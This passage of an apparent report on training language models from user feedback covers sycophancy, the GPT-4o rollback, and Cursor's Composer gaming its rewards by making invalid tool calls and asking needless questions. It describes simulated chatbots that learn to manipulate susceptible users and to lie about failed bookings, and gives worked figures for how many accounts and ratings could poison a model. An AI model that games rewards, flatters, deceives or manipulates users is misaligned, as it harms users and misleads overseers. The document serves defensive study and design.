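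A user may also like an answer that harms someone else. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes a user in real chat logs who praised the model after getting around its safety training.

A separate problem is that even patient users who want the truth may be unable to check it. Someone who asks a medical question usually can't tell whether a confident answer is correct. If a false answer is clearer and more reassuring than the true one, the user may honestly rate it higher.

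Users also rate only a small and unusual share of messages. Meta tested a chatbot trained partly on heart reactions, which users left on only about 0.1% of its messages. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that the hearts clustered in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing.

Suppose 80% of users prefer candour and rate one answer in 1,000, while 20% prefer flattery and rate one in 100. Those who prefer flattery then supply 71% of the ratings. If every user sees 100 answers and the developer accepts only one rating per account, their share falls only to about 62%, because most people who prefer candour never rate anything. A per-account cap reduces the weight of frequent raters but doesn't add the views of people who never rate. Asking a random sample of users for ratings would help more if those users responded.

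Finally, training can teach a model to influence the signal itself. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then compared three versions of the chatbot on live users, with at least a million prompts each:

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
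|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People tend to leave hearts at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The tuned models said goodbye more often and asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. At the highest weight, the model sometimes kept saying goodbye while the user continued the conversation.

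Hearts rose 28%, from about 1,000 to 1,280 per million messages. The paper's introduction describes this increase as compatible with maintaining helpfulness, which is hard to reconcile with a 16% fall in the helpfulness score.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

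The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI trains with several reward signals, each with its own weight. It believes that the changes together weakened the primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in weights can have this effect even if the primary signal is sound. Suppose flattery scores 0.3 lower than candour on the primary signal but 0.2 higher in users' ratings. Training then reduces flattery if the primary signal has more than 40% of the combined weight, and increases flattery if it has less.

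OpenAI's second account is less certain about the cause than its first. The first says that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback". The second gives an early assessment that each change "may have played a part". It says that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable answers and "likely" amplified the shift. It adds that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

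The most direct test would be to repeat the training without the thumbs signal and keep everything else the same, but neither account reports such a test. The episode is therefore good evidence that users can approve of a model that is getting worse, but weaker evidence that their ratings made it worse.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and no release test measured it. OpenAI released the version based on the positive results and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was poorly suited to catching sycophancy because it relied on ratings and usage, and people were rating the flattery highly.

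By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

### When the model treats a few users differently

A sycophantic model can be worse for some users than for others. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this in simulation before the GPT-4o update, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on good and bad ratings from users simulated by other language models.

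In one scenario, people told a chatbot therapist about a harmful temptation, such as taking drugs, and gave it good ratings if it encouraged them. In another, a booking assistant used a tool that failed, but users couldn't see the failure. Within a few rounds of training, the therapist encouraged harmful behaviour and the booking assistant often claimed that failed bookings had succeeded.

The researchers then made only 2% of the therapist's users susceptible, so that the rest no longer rewarded harmful advice. The background notes in the prompts described the susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the therapist. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users while giving appropriate advice to the vast majority of the others. The result also held when the notes didn't describe the susceptible users as gullible.

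The experiment shows what training can do with exploitable feedback if even a few people give it. The researchers designed the simulated users to give such feedback, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real people would.

The formula for the tuned model shows why a small share of susceptible users can be enough. The probabilities for each prompt depend on the scores of answers to that prompt, and the prompt includes whatever the model knows about the user. The share of susceptible users doesn't appear in the formula, though in practice it affects how quickly a model learns to treat them differently and how well the reward model can predict their ratings.

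Capping each user's influence doesn't prevent this. Suppose 200 of 10,000 users are susceptible and the developer clips every update to length M. The 200 can still move the average by 2% of M in every round. The other 9,800 users give good feedback, but mostly on conversations without the cues that identify susceptible users, so their ratings do little to correct the behaviour. The resulting behaviour works like a backdoor that nobody planted, triggered by signs that the user is susceptible.

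A median could suppress the change, since most users' updates would barely point in that direction. But it could also stop the model from learning to be more careful with the same 200 people. A median wouldn't help with the booking assistant either, because none of its users can see the failure.

Widespread harm seems to require a larger share of bad ratings. In the simulations in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's honesty score on a general test of deception fell substantially only when nearly 40% of users were biased. This is consistent with the 2% result, because a model can score well on a general test while treating a few people badly.

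### How Composer avoided bad scores

Cursor's live training, which retrains its coding model, Composer, every few hours, had similar problems even though it relied on what programmers did as well as what they said. Jackson and colleagues report two cases in which the model raised its score without doing better work.

The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid call. A discarded example couldn't receive a bad score, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. For example, if success scores 1, failure scores −1 and the chance of success is 30%, a real attempt scores −0.4 on average, while a discarded attempt effectively scores 0. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid calls as negative examples.

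The second problem arose because part of the reward depended on the model's edits. Composer could avoid the risk of a bad score by asking a clarifying question instead of editing. Some questions are useful, but the reward function never made it worthwhile to stop asking. Editing rates would have fallen sharply if Cursor hadn't noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function. Jackson and colleagues don't give the new formula.

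No user did anything wrong in either case. A limit on each programmer's contribution would have left both incentives in place, because they came from how Cursor turned everyone's behaviour into scores.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch with real users than in simulations, because people trying to get work done are less forgiving. This is plausible when code fails or a needed edit never arrives, but less reassuring for flattery or insecure code, which may satisfy the user.

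### Rewards that don't come from users

A developer can use a reward that doesn't depend on whether users are pleased, such as whether a program passes its tests. Such checks are scarce for conversation, and Meta relied mainly on trained annotators for its character chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of these chatbots. The researchers tried training reward models on users' reactions, but concluded that these models were unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning.

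Users often gave a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to the useful clarifying question before it, so the reward model favoured long answers over questions. They also tended to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery was common. The share of good ratings varied between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the reward model could predict ratings from the type of use instead of the quality of the answer.

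Meta also capped each character at 3% of the sampled conversations. This kept popular characters from dominating the data but didn't remove these biases. Nie and colleagues ended up using predicted user reactions only to help rank candidate answers when selecting training examples.

Annotators can also prefer agreement, so replacing users with them doesn't remove every bias. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. In the earlier example, a penalty of 0.2 on flattery would cancel its advantage and keep the rate at 20%. They prove that their correction changes the tuned model as little as possible while preventing an increase in sycophancy, but they didn't test it in training. The correction also requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and a model under strong optimisation may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

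A second model can also screen the training data. Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations, which often reduced bad behaviour. But afterwards the booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and started talking users out of booking, which the screening model was worse at recognising.

### Ratings after the outcome

Developers can also wait to collect ratings until users know how the advice turned out. *RLHS* (2025) presents a quicker version, in which evaluators see a simulation of the advice's results before they rate it. In three simulated consultancy tasks and experiments with people, models trained this way were more useful than models trained on immediate ratings, and user satisfaction remained high. The simulation has to be realistic, which is harder to achieve when advice has complicated effects over several years.

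After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI also announced that it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily, but its announcement includes no results. Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals, such as whether a user returns, can be much harder to predict from one answer.

Waiting also makes frequent retraining harder. If a model is retrained every five hours, feedback that arrives a week later concerns a model about 33 versions old. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on an older model's outputs makes training more likely to go too far. And waiting doesn't help with errors users never discover.

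### Fixed tests before each release

A fixed test can catch a harmful change that users like if the developer designs the test to look for it. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to treating behaviour problems as reasons to block a release.

Existing benchmarks may miss the harm, though. Williams and colleagues ran two sycophancy benchmarks and one for toxic language on their tuned models. Many of the models scored no worse than before, and when only 2% of the therapist's users were susceptible, the scores did not change. They also added ordinary safety data to the training, in some runs as much as 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harm but made the models look safer on the benchmarks.

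The test has to include the conversations in which the model has learned to behave badly. A developer could ask the model the same question on behalf of many users, changing only their backgrounds, and compare the answers. This would directly test for the behaviour in the therapy experiment, though it would still miss cues the developer didn't think to vary.

Developers can also test the reward model before using it, as Shapira and colleagues did with pairs of answers, one agreeing with the user and one correcting them. A test that only predicts users' reactions is less useful here. Han and colleagues' predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in hearts across ten versions of Meta's chatbot. Predictions that accurate would help developers block a version that users dislike, but a sycophantic version could pass easily.

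### Limits on total change

A developer can limit users' combined influence on the model instead of each user's influence. In the formula for preference tuning, this means keeping β small, so that a slight preference for flattery has only a slight effect.

Meta's experience gives some support for such limits. Nie and colleagues measured how often a reward model trained on user traffic gave each new version's answers the higher score. For most successful versions, it did so between 50% and 65% of the time. For version 12 the figure reached 70.7%, but a second reward model, trained on internal conversations, scored the new version higher only 43.7% of the time. In a seven-day trial of version 12, one measure of engagement barely changed and another fell by 2.9%.

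Meta then adopted a ceiling of 65%, with an ideal of 60%, and engagement improved again in the next three versions. That is encouraging, but Meta chose the ceiling after one failure and also changed other things, such as its instructions to annotators. Engagement is also a poor measure of harmful change driven by honest feedback, because people may talk more with a chatbot that flatters them.

Limiting how much a model changes in each release doesn't limit the total change over many releases. Suppose each version's answers beat the previous version's 60% of the time, according to the same reward model. Under the standard formula for such comparisons, the tenth new version would beat the original about 98% of the time. To limit the total change, the developer has to compare every version with the same trusted model and replace that model only after a separate review.

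Total limits apply to good and bad changes alike, so they also slow down improvements that users rightly want. Nor do they reliably prevent bad changes. Han and colleagues penalised distance from the original model, and their chatbot still learned to say goodbye too often. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) cites earlier research on models that become broadly harmful after training on a narrow set of bad examples. In that research, such a penalty reduced the harm but made the models perform worse.

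### Returning to an earlier version

The GPT-4o episode shows that a company can withdraw a bad update quickly if it has kept the previous version and notices the problem. OpenAI took about two days to decide on the rollback and another day to complete it. A company that released updates as often as Cursor could put out nine more versions in those first two days, each trained on reactions to a model that had already drifted. It would then have to restore a version older than all of them and avoid training on the affected feedback again.

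Slow drift is harder to reverse, because there may be no recent version without it, and going back several months would also discard useful improvements. Developers can instead correct the problem in later versions. When Meta's version 12 used too many emojis, for example, Nie and colleagues reduced them over the next three versions by changing the training data and the annotators' instructions. Repairs like this can preserve improvements, but users keep talking to the flawed model in the meantime.

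## Choosing the limits and arguing that they suffice

A developer that caps users' influence has to decide how tight the caps should be, and people outside the company need more than its word that they are tight enough. Safety-critical industries handle this problem with safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

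No developer appears to have published a safety case about poisoning through user feedback. System cards, the documents that labs release with new models, don't seem to make the argument either, though one of them may mention the problem in passing. The closest example is *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), which addresses the risk that people use an AI assistant to cause large-scale harm. It breaks the claim that this risk stays below some threshold into smaller claims that the developer can test separately. Much of this method also applies to feedback.

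### The claim and its parts

A company could claim that nobody with A accounts or fewer can cause a particular harm through ratings before the company notices and undoes it. Let m be the number of ratings that each account may contribute per training cycle, T the number of cycles an attack can run before the company stops it, and K the smallest number of hostile ratings that causes the harm. The claim is true if

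A · m · T < K

The formula gives no credit for honest corrections, since obscure subjects get few.

| Part | Evidence it needs | How it is most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| The harm | A written test with a pass mark fixed in advance | The attacker causes a different harm |
| K, hostile ratings needed | Attacks on a copy of the developer's own pipeline | Somebody invents a more efficient attack |
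| m, the cap | Code and logs that show what each account contributed | A second pipeline uses the same ratings without the cap |
| A, accounts one attacker can hold | Attempts to get accounts, market prices, records of bans | Accounts become cheaper |
| T, cycles before removal | Drills with planted changes | Nobody tests the subject the attacker chose |

The harm has to be specific enough to measure, for example that the model leaves out the server check in more than 10% of the programs it writes for a standard set of requests. K depends heavily on which harm is chosen. In *LLM Hypnosis*, 200 hostile ratings were enough to plant insecure code but not to change open-ended answers about invented creatures. A developer who measured K using those answers would badly overestimate how well the model resists attempts to make it write insecure code.

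K is also the hardest number to establish, because the claim needs a lower limit on K and experiments can only provide upper limits. If an attack succeeds with 100 ratings, K is at most 100. If it fails with 50, a better attack might still succeed with 50, so only a proof can provide the lower limit.

In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) studied simple classifiers that are defended by discarding outliers and training on the rest. They calculated an approximate upper bound on the damage from a broad family of attacks. They also constructed an attack that often did nearly that much damage, so the bound wasn't much too pessimistic. Two image datasets were resilient even under a simple defence, but 3% poisoned data could raise the error of a film review classifier from 12% to 23%. The calculation assumes a large dataset in which honest outliers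 have little effect.

Nobody appears to have done the same for preference tuning of a large language model, and privacy-based bounds are usually too loose to help. A developer therefore has to take the smallest K that any known attack has achieved and divide it by a safety factor chosen by judgement.

K may also change with the amount of honest data. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data can strengthen its effect. The experiments used small open-weight models and mostly harmless traits, such as a preference for owls, so it is unclear whether the same would happen with ratings on a large chatbot. If it does, a K measured among 10,000 honest ratings could be too high for a service with 100,000. The developer should measure K with several different amounts of honest data.

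The number of accounts will probably be the first of the five parts to fail. The company sets m and can estimate K and T, but the price of an account depends on phone companies and criminals. In the case below, 20 accounts are enough to invalidate the claim, and 20 US phone verifications cost about $5.

### A worked case

In this illustrative example, about 100 ratings with the same aim are enough to change the model's behavior on some obscure topic, and the company accepts five per account per cycle. An attacker then needs 20 accounts to succeed in one cycle. If each cycle continues training from the latest model and the effect of earlier ratings doesn't fade, five accounts can succeed in four cycles, and one account can succeed in 20.

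The company considers two more limits. It could count each rating from a new account as a fifth of a rating, and it could accept at most 30 ratings' worth of feedback from all users combined on any one topic per cycle.

| Limits | Accounts needed in one cycle | Accounts needed over four cycles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Five per account | 20 | 5 |
| Five per account, new accounts at a fifth | 100 new or 20 established | 25 new or 5 established |
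| Five per account, 30 per topic | No number is enough | 5 |
| All three | No number is enough | 25 new or 5 established |

With the topic cap, the claim no longer depends on how many accounts the attacker has, as long as the company stops him within three cycles (3 × 30 = 90). After that, the topic cap makes no difference, because five accounts can supply 25 ratings per cycle without reaching it. The margin is also small, since the topic cap fails in the second cycle if K is really 50.

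Three cycles last 15 hours at a company that retrains every five hours. OpenAI took about two days to decide to withdraw its sycophantic GPT-4o update, even though millions of people could see the flaw. A company that needs a week to decide, or about 33 cycles, would have to cut the topic cap to three ratings per cycle. It could instead set the cap per review, so that after 90 ratings on a topic, the system would accept no more until a person had compared the model's current answers with its old ones.

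If the attacker words his conversations so that the system files 20% of them under other topics, he can get 100 ratings into one cycle with 70 accounts, because 70 of his 350 ratings avoid the topic's cap and another 30 fit within it. He can also submit so many ratings on a topic that honest corrections are rarely among the 30 accepted. On popular topics, the cap would discard almost all honest feedback, so the company might apply it only to topics where few people give feedback.

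The lower weight for new accounts means an attacker needs 100 accounts instead of 20, unless they wait until 20 accounts are no longer new. The figure of 100 also assumes that a rating with a fifth of the weight does a fifth of the damage. That may be wrong if, as Souly and colleagues suspect, poisoning depends partly on how many training steps include poisoned data. Keeping a random fifth of new accounts' ratings, instead of lowering the weight of them all, would avoid this problem because the rest would never reach the model.

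A check before release reduces T. If each check has a 50% chance of catching a partly poisoned model, and the checks are independent, a four-cycle attack gets past all four about 6% of the time. The checks are unlikely to be independent, because a test with no questions about the attacker's topic will miss the attack every time, so the real figure could be close to 50%. When a check catches a poisoned model, the company also has to remove the ratings responsible, or they may enter the next cycle.

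### Testing with simulated attackers

To measure K, the developer can copy the training pipeline, add ratings from simulated hostile users to a real batch, and train as usual. The copy should process these ratings exactly as the live system would, including selecting conversations, removing duplicates and applying the caps. It should also be isolated so that the hostile ratings can't leak into the live data. The developer can vary the number of hostile ratings, starting from zero, and repeat the experiment for an obscure subject, a popular one, and one where the model already sometimes gives bad answers.

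Small experiments can miss an effect. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in bad answers from 5% to 10%, the developer needs about 430 answers from each of the two models. Training is also random, so a single failed attack doesn't prove much. If the attack fails in all of 20 training runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering this bound to 1% takes about 300 runs without a successful attack, which is feasible for a small model but hardly for a large one.

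A developer should tell its red team, the people it pays to attack the system, what the caps are and how the topic sorting works, because attacks designed for a specific defence can defeat it. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes how Tramèr and colleagues got around 13 published defences this way. Those defences protected finished models against misleading inputs, not against poisoned training data, but NIST also warns that attackers can bypass robust aggregation by calculating updates that satisfy its rules.

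Clymer and colleagues require each member of the red team to be more competent, on average, than the attackers they stand in for, with comparable resources and good incentives. In the main test, the developer tells red-teamers when it would have banned them, but lets them continue and adds a penalty to the time they have spent. A second team tries to get past the identity checks in a separate test, which determines the size of the penalty.

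The same division would suit feedback poisoning. One team could simulate as many accounts as it liked and measure how the damage grows as accounts are added, while a second team found out how many real accounts a person can get. If accounts then became cheaper, the developer would only have to repeat the second team's work.

The developer also needs to test T, for example by planting a harmless false fact in an internal copy of the model and timing how long monitoring staff who don't know about it take to find it. Clymer and colleagues allow a developer one month to correct a growing risk, a figure they call arbitrary. A month would be far too long for a model that retrains every five hours, because a single account could contribute 720 ratings in 30 days at five per cycle.

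### Finding what the ratings changed

General benchmarks are poor at detecting this kind of attack. In *LLM Hypnosis*, adding ordinary feedback slightly changed the general exam score, but adding hostile feedback did not. NIST notes that standard performance measures usually reveal attacks that degrade a whole model, but it calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against".

Narrow tests are more likely to detect changes caused by a few users, and the developer can use the feedback to choose them. It can list the topics where a few accounts supplied most of the latest ratings, then ask the old and new models the same open-ended questions about those topics. For code, it can search the generated programs for the insecure setting. *LLM Hypnosis* included such a check as well as another language model's assessment.

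If the new model behaves oddly, the developer can retrain it without the suspect accounts' ratings. This compares w(D) with w(D − u), as in the first section, but with u as a group of accounts. Retraining can start from the last checkpoint before the group's first rating, which takes much less compute than starting from scratch. Because two training runs can differ by chance, the developer should also do a run that instead leaves out an equal number of randomly chosen accounts. If the odd behaviour disappears only when the suspect accounts are removed, their ratings probably caused it.

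### Contribution logs and rollback

To remove an attack, the company has to know which ratings each version of the model learned from. For every rating, its log should contain:

- a pseudonym for the account, and the date
- the conversation and the version of the model that wrote the rated answer
- the topic, and the weight the rating had after all limits
- the training run that used it and the checkpoint that came out

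NIST describes a technique called poison forensics, which traces an attack on a deployed model to the malicious training examples. The company can then use the log to link those examples to accounts, restore the last checkpoint from before those accounts' first rating, and retrain on everyone else's feedback.

Some of that feedback comes from honest users reacting to the poisoned model, so the log must include the version number. The company can then leave out ratings of answers from affected versions, though after a slow attack this could mean discarding months of data. The log also has to go back at least as far as the longest attack the company wants to undo. If the company deletes the link between ratings and accounts after 30 days, it can't identify the attacker's contributions from the first 60 days of a 90-day attack.

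Such a log reduces users' privacy, because it records who asked about a disease or a divorce, and a thief or a court could obtain it. Removing user IDs, as Anthropic does, avoids some of this risk, but a company then can't remove one account's ratings later unless it keeps another link to the account. A reasonable compromise is to keep the conversations and the account links in separate systems and allow only a few people to join them. Some users could still be identified from the conversations alone, since people often identify themselves in what they type.

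If a user deletes a conversation, the company loses the record but the conversation's effect on the model remains, so an attacker could use deletion requests to hide evidence of an attack. The company could keep a minimal entry without the text, such as "five ratings on this topic in this training run". That would be enough to enforce the caps and find the affected checkpoints, but users may reasonably feel that it isn't what they meant by deletion.

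### What NIST and the EU ask for

NIST's taxonomy describes attacks and defences but imposes no duties. It illustrates the risks of online learning with Tay, the attempts to manipulate Gmail's filter, and an attack on VirusTotal, a service that analyses malicious software. Somebody submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal to make it misclassify that family. NIST treats Tay as a clear case of poisoning, which is more than the public evidence supports. NIST expects clipping and differential privacy to reduce poisoning by hostile updates, but not to stop it completely.

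The relevant duties in the EU's AI Act cover only high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, which usually excludes ordinary chatbots. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers of high-risk systems that keep learning must reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs. Another paragraph of Article 15 requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that manipulate training data.

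*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) discusses feedback loops, in which a model's outputs change the data it later receives, as a non-adversarial problem. The law's two duties therefore correspond roughly to honest drift and feedback poisoning. A developer needs a separate argument for each duty, because the formula above counts only hostile ratings.

Article 15 sets no maximum for one user's influence. It requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit vulnerabilities, which may not include a user who clicks thumbs up on his own account, since the service allows this. The sentence on data poisoning isn't limited to unauthorised parties, so it probably covers him anyway.

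None of this applies yet. A European Union regulation signed on July 8, 2026 set the starting date at December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the act's Annex III, and August 2, 2028 for systems covered by the product laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The amended article doesn't specify whether continual retraining counts as a significant change, which could determine whether online learners stay exempt.

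By September 2, 2027, the Commission must also publish guidance and a template for the plans that developers use to monitor high-risk systems after release. A developer could reasonably commit to a detection time in such a plan. When a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model, the EU's AI Office will usually supervise the system. The office can demand access to the system and appoint independent experts to examine it. It can also order the company to retain the data needed to assess compliance, which might include contribution logs that the company would otherwise delete.
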